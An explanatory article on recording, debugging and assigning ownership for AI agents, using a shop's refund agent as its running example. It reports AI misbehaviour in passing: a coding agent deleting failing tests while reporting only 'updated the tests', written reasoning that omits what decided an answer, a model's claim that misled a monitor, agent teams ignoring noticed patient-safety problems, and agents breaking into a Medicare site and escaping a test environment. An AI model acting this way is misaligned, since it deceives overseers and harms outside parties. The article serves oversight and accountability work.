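The harness should write the log from the calls it handles, not from the agent's account of its work. For example, a coding agent may summarise an hour of changes as "updated the tests" when it also deleted two tests that kept failing.

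### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose the refund agent refuses the customer with the cracked kettle. The trace shows that the model's input included a policy passage about opened glassware, and the kettle is made of glass. An engineer suspects that the passage caused the refusal.

The engineer can start by replaying the run, feeding the recorded model outputs and tool results back through the harness as a test would with mocks. This reproduces the run exactly if the harness version, the clock and everything else the code depends on are the same. Replay can reveal a fault in the harness, such as misreading the order date, but it can't explain why the model refused, because it reuses the recorded refusal instead of running the model again.

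To investigate the decision, the engineer has to send the recorded input to the model again, and the model may grant the refund this time, even at temperature 0. A single new run is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the agent refuses this claim 22% of the time with the passage and 3% of the time without it. If the engineer deletes the passage, runs the model once and sees a refund, that hardly shows the passage caused the refusal, because the agent would have granted the refund 78% of the time with the passage still there.

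The engineer needs many runs under each condition, with only one part changed:

| Model input | Runs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 100 | 22 |
| Without the glassware passage | 100 | 3 |

The difference is 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 28 points, so the passage clearly makes a refusal more likely. At 3 cents a run, the experiment costs $6.

It still doesn't prove that the passage caused this particular refusal, since the agent sometimes refuses without it. If the passage never prevents a refusal, the share of refusals that would not have happened without it is

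(22 − 3) / 22 = 86%

Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt, and small changes to a prompt can shift a model's behaviour. A better comparison would replace the passage with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as the policy on gift wrapping.

When the engineer has no suspected cause, rerunning the agent from several points in the trace can help narrow it down. Suppose 4% of runs from the beginning end in a refusal, compared with 22% of runs that start just after the agent searched the policy documents. The engineer would then examine what that search returned. The reruns need dummy tools so that the agent doesn't pay real refunds. Anthropic used a similar method when it reran Claude Mythos 5 after the cybersecurity incidents.

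Experiments like these are necessary because, as Nian and colleagues note, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The input contained the glassware passage, the order details, the customer's message and other material, and the trace doesn't show which of them mattered.

The engineer can run the experiment only while the same model version is available, and a provider may retire it with as little as 60 days' notice. If a customer complains three months after a refusal, the shop may still be able to replay the run but not to test what caused the model's decision.

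### What a model's written reasoning can explain

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If that reasoning contains the sentence "The kettle is opened glassware, so I must refuse", an experiment to find out why the model refused may seem unnecessary.

A model's written reasoning may not show what led to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were hidden in data accompanying the question. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

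Those models are old, and exam questions with planted hints are quite different from refund claims, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent. But the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete and still omit the deciding factor.

A model's reasoning can also reflect its decision accurately and still mislead the reader. For example, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, and Anthropic's monitor accepted the claim.

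Asking an agent afterwards why it did something is even less reliable, because the model generates a new answer from the text then in its input, which may not include the information it originally used.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder. They argue that its form varies between providers and versions, that it may contain private or proprietary information, and that a provider's contract may prohibit storing it. This is reasonable for an audit record, because the auditor can judge the action from the request, the policy and the result, but it would discard clues that are useful for debugging. An engineer who reads the sentence about glassware, for example, knows which passage to remove first. Where its contract allows, the shop could keep the reasoning with its debugging data and test any explanation the reasoning suggests.

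### Privacy, retention and cost

A full trace of a refund contains the customer's name, address and messages. If she mentions that the kettle burned her hand, the log also contains health information. In Shi and DiFranzo's study, only 9 of the 63 documents dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the principle of data minimisation in laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but don't offer a tested solution.

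The harness can remove passwords and card numbers before it writes a log entry, but this depends on the removal code working, and the code in Browser Use was faulty. Removing too much makes failures harder to diagnose, as Anthropic's privacy rules did during its serving faults in 2025.

#### Erasing data from a hash chain

Deleting a customer's entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by keeping personal data out of the chain. The recorder encrypts the full content of each event and stores it separately, and the chain contains only basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, and a hash of that content. If the shop destroys the key, nobody can read the content, but the chain remains intact.

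Each event has its own key, so the shop can give an auditor the keys to three disputed refunds without revealing the other 97 in the batch. However, the recorder calculates these keys from a single batch key, so anyone with the batch key can recalculate an event's key after it has been destroyed. To erase one customer's data, the shop would have to re-encrypt the rest of the batch and then destroy the old batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues also caution that whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining details reveal.

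#### How long to keep each part

The shop can keep different records for different lengths of time. It might keep full model inputs for 60 days, which covers most debugging, and the smaller refund records for as long as customers can dispute a payment. If a customer complains, the shop can keep the full text of the run involved until it has settled the case.

Storing the text takes much less space if the shop saves repeated parts only once. Suppose the kettle run's first prompt has 6,000 tokens and each later prompt adds 200. Three complete prompts contain 18,600 tokens, or about 74 kilobytes at four characters per token. At 20,000 conversations a day, the shop would store 1.5 gigabytes daily. But each prompt repeats the previous one, and perhaps 5,000 of the tokens are standing instructions and tool descriptions that are the same in every run. If the shop stores those once per agent version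 and saves only the new text from each call, it needs about 6 kilobytes per run, or 0.1 gigabytes a day. It should also save a hash of each complete prompt so that an engineer can confirm that the reassembled text is exactly what the model received.

Busy conventional services often save money by keeping a random sample of their traces. That works for measuring average response times, but if the shop kept 1% of its traces, it would have a 1% chance of finding the one behind a customer's complaint. The shop should keep the trace of every run that moved money, changed a record or refused a claim, and sample only the rest, such as questions about opening hours.

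### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

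The Act's list of high-risk uses would cover an agent that ranked a shop's job applicants, but not one that handled its kettle refunds. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not prescribe hash chains or any other cryptographic protection, so each company has to decide how well to protect its logs against alteration.

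## Ownership: who answers for an agent

A log can show that the refund agent refused a valid claim, but someone still has to read the log, pay the customer and prevent a repeat. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log is only evidence. Accountability also needs people who can question the company and require a correction, and someone at the company who has to answer them.

### How companies assign ownership of a service

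At the shop, the program that takes payments belongs to the payments team. Its engineers take weekly turns on call. When an alarm goes off, the on-call engineer gets a phone call, and a second engineer is called if the first doesn't answer. A code owners file, stored with the program, lists who is responsible for each part, and the version-control system uses it to send each edit to the right people for review. The shop also has an inventory of all its services and their owners, so an engineer who sees a strange error at night can look up whom to call.

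After a serious failure, the team holds a blameless review. The reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for the conditions that made the mistake easy. If an engineer deleted the wrong database, the reviewers would ask why the live and test databases had almost identical names. People describe their own mistakes more openly when they don't expect punishment. The team still assigns each repair to a named person, with a deadline.

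### One owner for the work of five groups

The refund agent doesn't fit neatly into one team, because different groups maintain its prompt, model, tools, policy and data. A responsibility table can record what each group answers for and which changes need the owner's agreement:

| Part | Maintained by | Answers for | Needs the owner's agreement to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Support automation team | Clear instructions and up-to-date tests | Change what the agent may promise |
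| Model | The provider, with the shop's platform team managing the contract | A suitable version and a tested replacement | Switch to another model |
| Tools | Payments team | Paying the right amount once | Add a tool or raise a limit |
| Refund policy | Customer service managers | Rules without gaps or contradictions | Change who qualifies |
| Order and customer data | Data team | Correct prices and delivery dates | Give the agent new kinds of data |
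| The whole agent | Head of refunds | The decisions customers receive | – |

Companies are most likely to leave out the last row. Suppose a parcel waits at a depot for three weeks, and the data team's records count its arrival there as delivery. The customer asks for a refund 12 days after the parcel reaches the house, and the agent refuses because 33 days have passed since the recorded delivery and the limit is 30. The records match what the courier sent, the policy is clear, the prompt includes an instruction to follow it, and the model did so. All five groups can truthfully report that their part worked, but the head of refunds can't, because the customer got the wrong answer.

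An owner needs the power to stop the agent, change it and see its logs. A manager who has to ask the payments team for a shutdown and the IT department for a trace is only a contact person. The shop can check whether the head of refunds is really the owner by asking them to do all three on a quiet afternoon. If the owner isn't an engineer, the engineer on call needs permission to stop the agent without waking the owner.

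### Agents whose creator has left

A member of staff can build a simple agent in an afternoon without telling anyone. Suppose a developer at a shop sets one up to email customers about late parcels, then leaves the job. If the agent uses the developer's login, it stops working when the shop closes the account, and customers stop hearing about their parcels. If it has a separate login, it keeps running, but its alarms go to an inbox that nobody reads.

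To avoid both problems, the shop can assign every agent to a team as well as a person, and its checklist for departing staff can include naming a new owner for each agent the person owns. It can also make an agent's access expire every six months unless the owner renews it. If nobody renews it, the shop should first remove the agent's ability to change anything and warn the team, in case the agent does something important that everyone has forgotten. When the shop retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's passwords and scheduled jobs but keep its logs.

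All this depends on the inventory. For each agent, it should list the owner and a deputy, the approved purpose, the current version, the permissions, and the model with its retirement date. Staff will forget to register some agents, so the organization should compare the inventory with records that don't rely on anyone's memory. For example, if each agent has its own key for the model provider's service, a monthly bill with 14 active keys and an inventory of 11 agents mean that three agents are running without a known owner.

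### When nobody wrote the decision

A blameless review of a conventional failure usually includes the person who wrote the faulty line or typed the wrong command, who can explain why it seemed right. When a model produced the refusal under review, there is no such person, and the agent's own explanation is unreliable. Reviewers can still rerun the recorded input and ask people who gave the agent this power, which tests covered this kind of claim, and why nobody noticed sooner.

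The supplier's control of the model also limits what a review can achieve. An engineer can repair a fault in the shop's own code, but if the fault is in the model, the shop can only report it, work around it or change models. The owner still controls how much depends on the model, and can lower the refund limit the same day.

Reviews can also stall over whether the agent or a user's misconfiguration caused the failure. Amazon, for example, attributed the Kiro outage to user misconfiguration. Both explanations can be true, and neither identifies who should prevent a repeat. If one wrong setting lets an agent delete a live system, both whoever designed the settings and whoever chose them should make changes.

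### Dividing responsibility between provider, deployer and user

Each party can make a reasonable case that the others should answer for a failure. The provider trained the model, knows most about its faults and is the only one that can retrain it. The deployer chose the task, the tools and the permissions, and earns money from the result. The user gave the instruction that started the agent.

Experts from 13 countries who worked with Singapore on research priorities in 2026 concluded that no single actor can make agents reliable and secure, because the work is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. They also judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

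Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government first published in January 2026, gives deployers more specific advice. It asks them to divide responsibilities among their own managers, product teams, security staff and users, and to agree with model developers and tool suppliers on who does what. Under the framework, people remain accountable for what the agent does. Users should also take some responsibility, provided the deployer has told them what the agent can do and trained those who use it at work.

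The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and calls for an inventory of AI systems and documented roles. NIST's work on agents, which began in early 2026, focuses on security and technical standards, including how to identify an agent and authorise its actions. Such standards would help establish whose agent did something, but not who should pay for the damage.

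A useful principle from legal theory is that responsibility should go to the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. If the agent pays $380 without approval, the deployer is responsible, because a few lines of code would have enforced the limit. If the provider's servers garble answers for two weeks, the provider is responsible, since no deployer can inspect those servers. If a customer sends a photograph of someone else's broken kettle, the customer is responsible. Many failures have more than one cheap remedy, though, and then the contract between the companies matters.

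#### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on a deployer's liability is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page on the website, which explained that the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused his claim.

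Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one page was right and another wrong. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

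The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that moved money. It also didn't settle whether the airline could recover the money from its software supplier. But the reasoning would apply easily to the shop. If its agent promises a customer free return postage, the shop will find it hard to argue that it isn't responsible for the promise.

Suppliers can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday for discrimination. The company's software screened applications for many employers. In July 2024, a US federal judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone acting on another's behalf. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

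Criminal law is harder to apply. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. When an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, it is hard to identify anyone who had that intention. Moffatt, by contrast, only had to prove a lack of reasonable care.

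### How banks assign responsibility for models

Banks have faced a version of this problem for decades. They use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and a faulty model can produce thousands of bad loans without any employee making an obvious mistake. Guidance from US regulators in 2011 divided the work of managing these models into ownership, controls and compliance. The business unit that used a model was responsible for it, and people who had not built the model had to validate it.

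Three federal agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas. Banks should make clear who is responsible for a model at each stage, from development to monitoring, and should keep an inventory of their models. Models should also face "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. A junior analyst whose bonus depends on the model's launch would lack at least the independence and the standing.

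The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The supplier may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still validate the model, monitor its results and check that it remains suitable.

However, a footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

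The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises that the excluded tools, including agents, still fall under banks' general duties to manage risk. It also notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has a separate framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework covers banks' use of what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in areas such as lending, payments and customer service. It has sections on accountability, independent challenge and extending model risk management to these systems. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

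The shop could copy the separation between owner and validator. The head of refunds would own the agent, and someone from finance, helped by an engineer outside the prompt team, would decide whether the tests justified a release. Such checks seem to be rare, or at least rarely described. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents on agents, and only 4 clearly showed that whoever validated an action was independent of the agent that took it.

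Two other banking practices would help. The Federal Reserve warns that a sound model becomes risky when people use it for a purpose it wasn't designed for, so the shop should validate the refund agent again before letting it handle warranty claims. Banks also consider risks that several models share. If six agents in the shop's inventory depend on one model, a fault in that model or its retirement could affect all six at once.

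The comparison has limits. A credit model produces a number that a bank can later check against whether the borrower repaid, and the model usually stays the same until someone retrains it. The refund agent acts on its own output, and changes to its memory or the provider's servers can alter its behaviour between validations. The validator therefore has to approve a particular version of the agent and the limits on what it may do, then keep checking the results.

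### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

In the 1960s, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an emergency if they believed others were present. They called this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found with five Claude models that something similar can happen when a company divides a job among several agents.

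In the main experiment, agents built a program that reads intensive-care records and decides whether to treat each patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and their business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

The researchers chose goals that conflict. The final test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, so even a perfect program would cost

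(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

A program that stayed within $1,000 could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

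More capable models don't always show a larger gap. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the safety score measured how well it avoided misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent or from the same team's results on another task.

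#### Why the teams did worse

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Agents kept to their assigned parts, and some that noticed a problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these three behaviours could explain. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 3.9 points, so the behaviours accounted for

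(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 84%

of the gap. The same calculation for different ways of organising the team gave these results:

| Set-up | Gain in safety score over the basic team | Gain left after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
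| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

One of the eight coders was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to edit any file. The gain from this role came mostly from more testing and fixing. The project manager's document setting out safety requirements for everyone hardly affected testing or fixing, but seems to have made each agent more cautious. Combining the two was the most reliable set-up on both software tasks, though it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

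Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap in the sepsis task. Having agents review one another's work did not close it either, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Human organisations have the same difficulty when everyone is supposed to own a service.

The 84% figure warrants some caution. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research.

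#### Why a safety lead cannot be the owner

An organization that runs a team of agents would have good reason to appoint one of them as safety lead. But the lead in this experiment ran on the same model as the other agents, so it could share their blind spots. It could edit every file, but none of them contained the hospital's budget. Someone had to notice that the two goals were incompatible and decide how many missed cases were acceptable. That decision belongs to a person with authority over both money and patient care.

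The lead agent's role also ends with the run. If a patient's family complains a year later, they need a person who can look into the case, offer compensation and answer to a court. A lead agent may reduce such complaints, but it can't take responsibility for them.

### Telling others about an incident

An agent's owner also has duties to people outside the company, who may need to protect themselves from a failure they cannot see.

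In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had given it the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released to parliament:

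| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent fails to get non-public data from one agency, then breaks into the Medicare statistics site and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old test and training runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
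| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have learned of the breach |

The email arrived 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information. But the flaw let outsiders run commands on the server without a password, and for those 29 days the agency didn't know it needed to fix it.

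OpenAI had made the model and was running the agent itself, so it was both provider and deployer, and its responsibility was not in dispute here. It later apologised and, as Fischer and Presta report, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Australia's prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

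The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's own procedures, designed for malicious attacks, were not suited to recognising a new kind of incident. That helps to explain why the news took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. The review recommends considering mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

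#### What the law requires

Several laws already set deadlines for AI developers, but their definitions exclude most incidents so far. Banks have a stricter rule for serious breaches (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*).

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
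| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | The same kind of developers | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| US federal banking rule | Banks | 36 hours |

Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent break-in so far has clearly met the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident, and that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report one. A 72-hour reporting period that began on August 12 would have ended on August 15, almost four weeks before OpenAI's email. Even if a company has to report a break-in to a regulator, the victim may not hear about it.

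In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that similar incidents in future may not qualify. Fischer and Presta consider the question open, because the Act's definition of a reportable incident centres on death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

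None of the rules for AI developers would apply to the shop, but data-protection law might. If the refund agent sends one customer's address to another customer, a shop in the EU generally has 72 hours from learning of the leak to tell the data-protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

The owner should plan how to report incidents before one happens. The plan should list whom to contact at the provider, the payment company and the regulator, and name who writes to customers. It should also let the engineer on call send a first notice with incomplete facts, and require a phone call if nobody acknowledges the notice within a few hours.
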